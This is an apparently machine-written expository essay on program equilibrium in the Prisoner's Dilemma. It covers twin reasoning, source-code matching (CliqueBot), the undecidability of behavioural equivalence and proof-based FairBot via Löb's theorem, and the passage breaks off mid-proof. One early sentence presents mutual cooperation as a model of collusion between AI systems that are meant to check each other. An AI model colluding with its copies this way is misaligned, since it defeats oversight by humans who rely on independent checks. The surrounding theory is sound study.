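# Cooperation between copies of a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what a shared oracle adds

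## The game, programs as players, and what counts as the same program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Open-source game theory, a small field that draws on economics, logic and computer science, studies what happens in this game when the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code.

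Two such programs may be copies of one another. An opponent who reasons exactly as you do is rare for people but ordinary for software. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of two copies of GPT-4 in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Researchers have asked whether copies have a reason to cooperate, and what changes if both can consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do. "Cooperate" is a neutral term here, because an outcome that is good for the two players may be bad for everybody else. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems whose job is to check each other.

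### The payoffs

Let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

U1 = 2q − p

U2 = 2p − q

In words, cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2. Setting p and q to 1 or 0 produces the four possible outcomes, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates (q = 1) | Player 2 defects (q = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
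| Player 1 cooperates (p = 1) | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects (p = 0) | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defection pays 1 more in both cases because player 1 has no control over the term 2q in the formula, and the remaining term, −p, is largest when p is 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for player 2. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

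Any four payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma if they rank, from highest to lowest, as lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and lone cooperation. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes a version in which each player chooses between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising a stranger's by 3. Replacing the 3 with a 2 and subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the table above.

In these formulas, each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on its own move and another that depends only on the opponent's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this property additive separability. Because of this property, the expected payoffs depend only on the probabilities p and q, whether the two players randomise independently or use the same coin flip. Other versions of the game can lack it.

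### Three terms for describing outcomes

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is mutual defection, because whenever p is above 0, player 1 gains p by lowering it to 0, and player 2 likewise gains q by lowering q to 0.

An outcome is Pareto optimal in a given set when no other outcome in the set makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Of the four cells in the table, only mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation is better for both players. A Pareto optimal outcome need not be fair. Each lone-defection cell is Pareto optimal, even though the cooperator gets −1, because every other cell gives the defector less. If the players may randomise, the Pareto optimal outcomes are those in which at least one of them cooperates for certain. When p and q are both below 1, raising both by the same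 small amount adds that amount to both payoffs. Pareto optimality also depends on which outcomes are in the set, so mutual defection is Pareto optimal in a set that contains nothing else.

A fixed point is a set of moves, or of probabilities of moves, that stays the same when every player responds to it. If each player takes the other's probability of cooperating as given and maximizes its own payoff, it always defects, so the only fixed point is mutual defection. In general, a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this kind of response. If each player instead copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points. If player 1 copies player 2 while player 2 does the opposite of player 1, no pair of definite moves is a fixed point, but a pair of probabilities is. If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate, then p = q and q = 1 − p, so both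 equal one half.

The fixed points of a pair of rules need not determine what happens. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) raise this objection to an earlier proposal that looked for fixed points of strategies which depend on each other's output. They argue that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, and that the proposal then gives no algorithm a player could run.

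### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", perhaps at random, and the players receive the payoffs for those moves. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which coined the term in its title, bases the idea on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Its example is two programmers who must each instruct a shared computer whether to open a private resource, such as disk space, to public use. Each would like to use the other's disk space but would rather keep their own private.

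A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect form one, because no program can earn more than plain defection against an opponent that ignores what it reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in definite moves survives when programs replace the moves. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code, but reading can add other equilibria. The dominance argument held q fixed while p varied, whereas in a program game q may depend on which program produces p, so a player who switches programs may also change the opponent's move. The oldest way to exploit this is a program that cooperates only with its exact copy.

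That program needs access to its own text. It can rebuild the text by quining, which means storing a description of itself with a gap in it and filling the gap with the same description. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves the theorem.

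Authors differ on whether the rules should give a program its own source code. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, gives each program only its opponent's code number, and so has to prove that a self-recognising program exists. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives each program the source code of both and notes that quining would yield the same results.

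### Why a program cannot simply run its opponent

Access to the other's source code suggests an obvious strategy: run the opponent's program and see what it does.

```
copycat = "run other_text with my_text as its input, and play the same move"
```

Copycat runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move, so it defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. When copycat plays against its own copy, player 1's program starts by simulating player 2's program, with the text of player 1's program as input. The simulated program has the same first instruction, so it starts simulating player 1's program, which starts simulating player 2's, and so on without end. None of these simulations ever reaches the step of choosing a move. A faster computer would not help, because each simulation contains another one just as large.

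Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that copycat would work if the players submitted their programs one after the other. If the first player submits copycat, the second, knowing this, has good reason to submit a program that cooperates. The problem arises when both players submit copycat at once.

The payoffs to two copycats depend on the convention for programs that never finish. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when a program doesn't halt. Oesterheld assumes either that programs always halt or that a program that runs forever is treated as making a default move, such as defection. With defection as the default, two copycats get 0 each, although each would have returned the other's cooperation. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points of the copying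 rule, but the computation never reaches either.

### Three kinds of sameness

Writers on this subject call two programs program-equivalent when they run the same decision procedure. "The same decision procedure" can mean at least three things, with different consequences for how the programs play.

The strictest reading is identical source text. Here both players submit the same silly program, which looks only at the number of characters in the opponent's text:

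```
player 1 = "if length(other_text) is even: cooperate, else defect"
player 2 = "if length(other_text) is even: cooperate, else defect"
```

The text between the quotation marks has 53 characters, including spaces. That is an odd number, so both programs defect. They had to make the same move, because each applies the same rule to the same string. This kind of sameness is trivial to check by comparing the two files, but it is also very strict, since one extra space makes the texts different.

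A looser reading is identical behaviour, which means that the two programs give the same output for every input, however differently their authors wrote them:

```
player 1 = "if length(other_text) is even: cooperate, else defect"
player 2 = "if length(other_text) is odd: defect, else cooperate"
```

These two rules give the same move for every input text, but the programs make different moves when they play each other. Player 2's text has 52 characters, one fewer than player 1's, so player 1's program receives a text of even length and cooperates, while player 2's program receives one of odd length and defects. Player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2. Programs that compute the same function can therefore make different moves, because each receives the other's text and the texts differ. Two copies of player 2's program would each receive 52 characters and cooperate. Identical behaviour ensures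 equal moves only if the programs also respond alike to any two opponents that behave alike. Cooper and colleagues count this property as an advantage of programs that run their opponents instead of inspecting the text.

Another drawback of identical behaviour is that no algorithm can recognise it in general. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any two programs behave the same. For any program M, we could write a player that runs M and cooperates once M has finished. This player behaves like the program that always cooperates exactly when M finishes, so comparing the two would reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that no algorithm can settle that question for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia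 of Philosophy proves the theorem by much the same construction.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but we can still decide some cases. For example, it is easy to see that the two rules above agree. Programmers can also use a cruder test. Cooper and colleagues want their programs to detect whether an opponent's output depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem makes this undecidable, so their programs check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all.

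The remaining reading is the same procedure given different inputs. A program may receive something besides the opponent's text, such as its role in the game:

```
player 1 = "if my_role is 1: cooperate, else defect"
player 2 = "if my_role is 1: cooperate, else defect"
```

The two texts are identical, but only player 2 defects. Tennenholtz uses this device on purpose in the program behind that article's most general theorem. Every player submits the same file, and a variable holding the player's number determines which part each copy plays.

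Random numbers are another such input. Cooper and colleagues treat every program as deterministic and supply the randomness from outside, as a sequence of numbers that the two programs may or may not share. If a program cooperates when its first random number is below one half, two copies reading the same sequence always make the same move, while two copies with separate sequences make different moves half the time. In both cases, p and q are equal and each player's expected payoff is one half.

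Two deterministic programs with identical text and identical inputs must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The programs that count characters reach one or the other because of how many characters they happen to count, regardless of the payoffs. For programs that choose by their payoffs, the open question is whether being identical gives them any reason to cooperate or only ensures that they make the same move.

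## The argument that a copy should cooperate with its copy

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a player faces an exact copy of itself and knows it. "Copy" here means a program with identical source text. The argument that such a player should cooperate has four steps:

1. The two players run the same program on the same input, so they make the same move.
2. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
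3. Each player prefers mutual cooperation, which pays it 1, to mutual defection, which pays it 0.
4. Each player should therefore cooperate.

The argument doesn't require either player to care about the other or to make a promise. Its first three steps are fairly safe when stated carefully. Most of the disagreement is about whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Where the argument comes from

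In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) traces the argument to a 1966 book by Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist. Rapoport's players are completely rational people who know everything about their situation, including that the other player is rational. Each can expect the other to reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. Rapoport did not insist on the argument, and later supported a different solution to the dilemma. The version with twins comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

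Nozick's paper also made Newcomb's problem famous. In that problem, someone can take a thousand dollars in plain view, and also receives a million only if a predictor expected them to leave the thousand. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two prisoners are in the same position. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million exactly when the other leaves theirs. One way to predict someone's choice is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The other prisoner can serve as the replica, and the more alike the two are, the better the prediction. Lewis allows many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom duplicate and a pattern of bits in a computer.

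Hofstadter (1985) argues for cooperating in an essay first published in *Scientific American* in June 1983 and collected in *Metamagical Themas*. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reason dictates an answer to the dilemma, every rational player will reach it, so either they all cooperate or they all defect. Each player does better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so Hofstadter concludes that they will all cooperate. He calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on that, and so on indefinitely.

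Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. Each friend sent in a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

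These friends were not copies of one another, so their choices don't test the argument for exact copies. Human twins are not exact copies either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, but that there is no suggestion they do so because of this argument.

### Whether copies must make the same move

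Two players with identical text can still make different moves if their inputs differ, as with the program that looks up its own role, or if their memories differ. Howard defines a program to include any stored data it uses, so two players that use different memories are not copies.

Randomness needs a different repair. Copies that draw separate random numbers can make different moves, but they still share one probability of cooperating, p. The argument works if we put probabilities in place of moves. Setting q equal to p in the payoff formula gives

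U(p, p) = 2p − p = p

Each player's expected payoff equals p, the probability with which both cooperate. The best common strategy is therefore p = 1, which involves no randomness.

Hofstadter does the same calculation for two players with his own payoffs and gets 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. In some other versions of the dilemma, certain cooperation is not the best choice. Suppose a lone defector got 4 instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two copies that randomised separately would then each expect 3p − 2p², which is highest at p = 3/4, where each expects 1.125, compared with 1 for certain cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a condition that rules this out in symmetric games: mutual cooperation must give each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. With the original payoffs of 2 and −1, that average is one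 half, so the condition holds.

The argument also depends on whether a player is choosing a probability or a move. Suppose two copies have settled on cooperating with probability p = 1/2, and one of them has just drawn "cooperate" but considers defecting. Its draw carries no information about the other's, so the other still cooperates with probability 1/2. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 1, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 0. Lewis therefore sees no puzzle when two players are alike only in tending to choose at random, because every theory of rationality then recommends defection. Hofstadter would object that a player who ignores an unwelcome roll of the dice never decided to abide by it. If one copy's program overrides "cooperate" in this way, so does the other's, and their shared probability of cooperating was 0 from the start.

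The payoffs imply that each player prefers mutual cooperation. Someone might object that two copies are really one individual, so there is no dilemma to solve. Howard replies that the two programs could share only the subroutine that plays this game and differ in everything else. Their interests also stay separate. If each copy cared about the sum of the two payoffs, p + q, it would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, and the argument about copies would be unnecessary.

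### From a shared move to a reason to cooperate

Lewis grants that the partners may be certain to decide alike, but still thinks that each should defect. This follows from causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Neither copy's move affects the other's, so a player should hold q fixed when comparing moves. The dominance argument then applies, because cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q.

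Under evidential decision theory, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if this one does, and b the probability that the other defects if this one does. Cooperating is then worth 2a − 1 and defecting 2(1 − b), so cooperating is better when the average of a and b is above 3/4. Lewis derives the general form of this threshold, which is only 0.5005 for a thousand dollars against a million. Even a rather poor replica is therefore enough to make the two theories recommend different acts. With an exact copy, a and b are both 1, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. Doubt about whether the other player is a copy can lower both a and b.

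In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent asks what its decision procedure should output, given everything that depends on that output. Two copies run the same procedure, so if it outputs "defect", both players defect, and the comparison is again between 1 and 0.

| Theory | How a player treats its copy's move | Worth of cooperating | Worth of defecting |
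| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | As fixed, whatever the player does | 2q − 1 | 2q |
| Evidential | As something its own move is evidence about | 1 | 0 |
| Functional | As a second output of its own procedure | 1 | 0 |

Each of these verdicts depends on an assumption that the other side need not accept. The evidential case assumes that an act can be worth doing for what it indicates. Howard mentions the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. The Calvinist believes God settled the matter long ago, so abstaining is at best a sign of salvation. To a causal theorist, the cooperating copy makes the same mistake. An evidential theorist can point out that copies who reason evidentially get 1 each, while copies who follow causal decision theory get 0. Lewis would answer that each cooperator could have got more by defecting, given what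 its partner did.

Functional decision theorists can treat the Calvinist and the copy differently because the other copy's move comes from running the player's own decision procedure, while God's decree does not come from running the believer's. But they have to assume that a player can sensibly suppose its procedure gives an output that it does not actually give. The output of a deterministic program on a known input is as much a mathematical fact as the answer to 507 divided by 13. Hofstadter remarks that schoolchildren figure out that answer rather than choose it. Philosophers have no agreed account of what else would be true if the answer were 49.

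Causal decision theory also has trouble with impossible cases. Suppose both copies are going to cooperate. Causal theorists object that either copy would have got 2 by defecting. But that would require its partner to cooperate while running the same program on the same input. Causal theorists can accept that this never happens, because they care about what would follow if one act changed and everything it does not cause stayed the same. Hofstadter thinks this misses the point because "Choosing D undermines your reasons for doing so", since a player's copy is more certain to find the same reasons for defecting the better those reasons are.

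Leslie (1991) tries to keep the idea of control without causation. He imagines having a perfect double in another half of the universe. To get a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for guaranteeing that things get done. He also thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie's argument does not refute Lewis, who already allowed for complete certainty that the partners will decide alike and denied that it gives either of them a reason to cooperate.

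### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore regards cooperation in the one-shot dilemma as a plain mistake. In his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he calls Rapoport's argument the Symmetry Fallacy. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) compares this reasoning to a mother scolding a naughty child by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His answer is "I am not everybody; I am just me." If the child's behaviour won't affect what anyone else does, it doesn't matter what would happen if it did. Binmore finds the same error in Spinoza and in Kant's categorical imperative.

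An earlier passage by Binmore, which Barasz and colleagues quote, adds that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them when they play badly. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play would have won if the opponents had played correctly. This seems right about Hofstadter's friends, since each of the six cooperators received $15 and would have received $39 by switching to defection. The point is much weaker against a player who knows that its opponent is an exact copy, because that opponent reasons the same way.

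People also disagree about what the payoffs mean. Many economists treat them as a record of what a player would choose. On that reading, writing 2 for lone defection and 1 for mutual cooperation means that the player would defect if it knew the other was going to cooperate, and the other column means that it would also defect if it knew the other was going to defect. Defection is then rational by the definition of the game. Someone who favours cooperating with a copy can accept this definition but deny that it settles what a copy should do, because a copy has to choose without knowing the other's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that formal work on the dispute has brought out subtle assumptions about rationality, and that each view still has committed supporters.

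### The designer's question and the running program's question

All three theories give the same answer to a closely related decision, in which an engineer writes one program that will play both sides of the game. Both copies will use whatever probability p she puts in the file, and each will earn p, so she should write p = 1 if she wants either copy to do well. This holds for causal decision theory too, because writing the file causes both moves.

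Once the program is running, causal decision theory recommends that this copy defect, given that another copy is running elsewhere. An engineer who accepts causal decision theory therefore has a reason not to build that theory into a program that will meet its copy.

Howard replaced people with programs partly to avoid what he calls the "murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". We can study which programs do well without deciding whether a program has a choice. The programs don't need a theory of rationality either. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, observes that the earliest programs in this field follow a rule their author wrote down and do not compute expected utility.

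A program game usually has two designers, and each chooses only one program. If player 1's designer submits a program that always cooperates, player 2's designer can submit one that always defects and get a payoff of 2. The designers could use the formula U(p, p) = p to find the best program for them if they had to submit the same one, but they can submit different ones. A designer who wants to cooperate safely needs a program whose cooperation depends on what the other program is or does.

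Two identical programs do not always cooperate. A best-response program predicts the other player's move, treats it as fixed and plays the move with the highest payoff against it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, reasoned in much the same way. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that the others were similar, and so expected six or seven cooperators. He calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter points out that defecting would have earned him more for any number of cooperators.

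When a best-response program faces its exact copy, both therefore defect, whatever value of q each predicts, and each gets 0. Both would still defect if an oracle made every prediction correct. The twin argument gives a designer a good reason to choose a different procedure, but it does not change what two copies of this one will do.

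## Cooperation by checking that the source code is identical

Two best-response programs with the same text defect against each other because neither makes any use of the fact that the texts match. The simplest remedy is to make the match itself the condition for cooperating:

```
CliqueBot = "if other_text == my_text: cooperate, else defect"
```

The program compares its own source code with its opponent's, character by character. It never runs its opponent, so it avoids the endless chain of simulations that copycat gets stuck in and always chooses a move. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself.

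CliqueBot gets 1 against its exact copy, 0 against a program that always defects, and 2 against a program that always cooperates. It can never get −1, the payoff for cooperating while the opponent defects, because it cooperates only with its exact copy, which also cooperates.

### Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Both comparisons succeed, so p = q = 1 and each player gets 1. Now let player 2 submit any other text, while player 1 keeps CliqueBot. Player 1's comparison fails, so p = 0, and player 2's payoff becomes

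U2 = 2 × 0 − q = −q

This is at most 0, so player 2 loses at least 1 by switching. The game is symmetric, so player 1 would also lose at least 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The proof doesn't depend on what the replacement program does. Even if it randomises or predicts player 1's move perfectly, player 1's program defects because the two texts differ. The only remaining case is a submission that isn't a valid program, which Tennenholtz handles by giving anyone who submits one a payoff worse than any outcome of the game.

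A designer who follows causal decision theory can accept this proof, because her choice of program causally affects the other player's move. For the same reason, Binmore's objection to the twin argument does not apply to the choice of a program.

Two copies can therefore cooperate without an oracle, a proof about each other or a second round. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the designers need the right expectations. If player 2's program always defects, player 1 gets the same payoff from CliqueBot as from plain defection, and the programs cooperate only if player 2 switches to CliqueBot as well.

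### Four versions of the same idea

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four early works that describe this program. The earliest is an unpublished 1984 article by the economist Preston McAfee. Howard found the same result independently and learned of McAfee's article just before going to press in 1988. Howard credits Binmore with the idea of studying players who have their code numbers written on their foreheads.

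Howard calls the program MIRROR and writes it by quining. The BASIC version has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 store a copy of those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the stored copy twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then the opponent's data lines.

Howard also imagines a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays the other nine once. With the payoffs used here, each MIRROR program gets 4, from its four meetings with copies, and each defector gets 0. (Howard's payoffs are 1 higher in every cell, so his totals are 13 and 9.) If everyone else uses MIRROR, a small group of newcomers with a different program does badly, because every MIRROR program defects against them.

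Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 textbook on bounded rationality takes the self-recognising program from Howard. Rubinstein treats the choice of program as a game, in which it is an equilibrium for both players to choose this program. He says the same device works in other two-player games and leaves the proof as an exercise. Tennenholtz added a formal language for the programs and a theorem that covers random moves and any number of players.

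### Which payoffs programs can reach

The theorem says that program equilibria can reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing their own probabilities, without a shared coin. They are individually rational if no player gets less than a certain punishment payoff, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point. This is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. For player 1 in our game it is

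v1 = min over q of (max over p of (2q − p)) = min over q of 2q = 0

Player 1's best response to any q is p = 0, which gives a payoff of 2q. Player 2 can minimize this payoff by setting q to 0. The harshest punishment is therefore defection, and the punishment payoff is 0 for both players.

To reach a chosen pair of probabilities, both players submit the same file, with those probabilities written into it as a target:

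```
if other_text == my_text:
    cooperate with probability target[my_role]
else:
    defect
```

With a target of (1, 1), this program behaves like CliqueBot. If a player submits any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching if the target gives both at least 0. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than 0, because a program that always defects gets 2q or 2p, which are never negative.

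The target must therefore satisfy 2q − p ≥ 0 and 2p − q ≥ 0, which means each player's probability of cooperating must be at least half the other's.

| Target (p, q) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Can a program equilibrium reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | No |

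The reachable payoff pairs form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). At (1.5, 0), player 2 always cooperates and gets 0, but could not earn more with any other program. So the theorem allows very unequal outcomes, and it does not determine which outcome the players will reach. If one designer writes the target (1, 1) into the program and the other writes (1/2, 1), the texts differ and both players get 0.

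The ban on shared coins makes no difference in this game because the payoffs are additively separable. It matters in the variant where a lone defector gets 4. In that variant, using a shared coin to choose which player defects alone would give each player an expected payoff of 1.5, which they cannot both get by randomizing independently.

The folk theorems are similar results for repeated games, in which players punish a defector in later rounds. A program can punish a defector within a single round because it reads the opponent's source code before it moves.

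### One extra space

The same strictness that protects CliqueBot makes it fragile. Suppose the second programmer types two spaces after the colon:

```
player 1 = "if other_text == my_text: cooperate, else defect"
player 2 = "if other_text == my_text:  cooperate, else defect"
```

Both comparisons fail, so both programs defect and each player gets 0. Renaming "other_text" to "their_text" would have the same effect. The two programs differ in behaviour as well as spelling, since each cooperates with a text that the other defects against.

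Two programmers who have the same idea are therefore unlikely to benefit from it unless they also agree on the exact source code. If each makes ten arbitrary choices between two equally popular ways of writing something, their texts will match once in 1,024 times, which gives each player an expected payoff of less than 0.001. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. I think this is right about programs that strangers write separately, but it doesn't apply to copies of one file, because their texts match from the start.

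With more players, the population splits into cliques. Howard observes that adding a few spaces to the program creates a new type that cooperates only with its own type. If ten players form two cliques of five and everyone plays everyone else once, each player gets 4, compared with 9 if all ten were in a single clique. Cooper and colleagues imagine the second version coming from a different community of programmers. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", though each program treats a near-copy exactly as it treats any other program that isn't identical to it, including one that always defects.

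One partial repair is for a program to remove spaces and standardise variable names before comparing. This would fix the example above, but not cases where the programmers arranged the steps differently.

A program could also contain a list of source texts and cooperate with any opponent whose text is on it. Howard notes that one can even write two programs that cooperate with each other but don't recognise their own copies. But the programmer has to check that every program on the list would cooperate in return, since a mistake could leave a player with a score of −1, which CliqueBot always avoids. Barasz and colleagues object that such a list takes the set of cooperators as given and leaves the programmer to do all the reasoning about whom to trust.

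Howard's suggestion of comparing only the subroutines that play this game has a different weakness, which is that an opponent might contain the right subroutine but never use it. Biologists discuss a similar problem with the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others with the label. A mutant with the label but not the altruism can exploit the rest. As Howard says, a program that compares whole texts is safe from such mutants because the label is the program itself. Comparing only a part is safe if one can establish that the opponent will use that part, but for an arbitrary program that requires reasoning about its behaviour.

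### Testing for the same behaviour

A program could instead ignore the text of its opponent's source code and cooperate with any program that behaves the same way it does. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) consider this in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide in general whether another program behaves the same way.

Suppose that someone has written a program S that always reaches a move, and that is meant to cooperate with exactly those programs that give the same move as S for every input. Someone else can then write this opponent:

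```
T = "run S with my_text as its input
     if S cooperates: run S on other_text and play the opposite move
     if S defects:    run S on other_text and play the same move"
```

T always reaches a move too, because S does. There are two cases:

- If S cooperates with T, then T plays the opposite of S's move for every input, so S has accepted a program that never agrees with it. S cooperates with its own copy, so T defects when it plays S, and S gets −1.
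- If S defects against T, then T plays the same move as S for every input, so S has rejected a program that behaves exactly as it does. T cooperates and gets −1.

S therefore fails at its task in both cases, and any improved version of S would fail too, because the same construction produces an opponent for that version. A program that cooperates with its own copy and is safe from exploitation must defect against some programs that behave just as it does. CliqueBot is the most extreme example, because it defects against every program whose source code differs from its own.

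We can avoid the argument by limiting what the programs can do. Van der Hoek and colleagues replace general programs with decision trees that branch on conditions about the players' moves. Players with differently written trees can then both cooperate. However, checking whether a set of trees has any consistent outcome is NP-complete, so the work may grow very quickly with the size of the problem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* instead relies on similarity rather than exact identity.

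Requiring identical behaviour is also stricter than necessary. Player 1 only needs to know what player 2's program will do in this one game, and two programs can differ on millions of inputs that will never come up. A program can sometimes prove or simulate what its opponent will do in the game even when the opponent's source code is very different from its own.

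## Cooperation by proving or simulating what the other program will do

Copycat, which runs its opponent and repeats the opponent's move, never finishes against its own copy. Researchers have found two ways for a program to cooperate with programs that cooperate and still reach a move. It can look for a proof that its opponent cooperates, or it can simulate the opponent with a small chance of stopping at each step. Neither method needs an oracle or identical source code.

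### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues call the basic proof-based program FairBot:

```
FairBot = "if PA proves that other_text cooperates with my_text: cooperate, else defect"
```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms about whole numbers. Since we can encode any program or proof as a number, PA can also prove statements about what programs do.

Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself. A proof in PA that the copy cooperates seems to require a proof that the copy finds a proof that the first program cooperates, and so on without end. Mutual cooperation, where both searches succeed, and mutual defection, where both fail, also both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that both searches succeed.

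Let "PA ⊢ φ" mean that PA proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, written in the language of arithmetic, that PA proves φ. The theorem is

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if PA can prove it, then PA proves φ. So PA proves □φ → φ only for statements that it can prove anyway, although one might expect it to do so for every φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. In that case □φ → φ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

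The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, and has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". This is possible for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text.
2. If PA proves Ψ, it also proves that it proves Ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these two results give a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□Ψ → □φ).
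3. The theorem assumes that PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). Combining this with step 2 gives PA ⊢ (□Ψ → φ).
4. The statement □Ψ → φ is exactly what Ψ says, so PA proves Ψ. It therefore also proves □Ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

Ψ refers directly to its own provability, so the endless chain of proofs about proofs never starts.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two programmers write FairBot separately, so their source code differs. Let A be the statement that player 1's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that player 2's FairBot cooperates.

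1. Player 2's program cooperates if PA proves that player 1's does. PA can establish this from the source code, so PA ⊢ (□A → B).
2. Likewise, PA ⊢ (□B → A).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Therefore PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (A and B)).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ (A and B).

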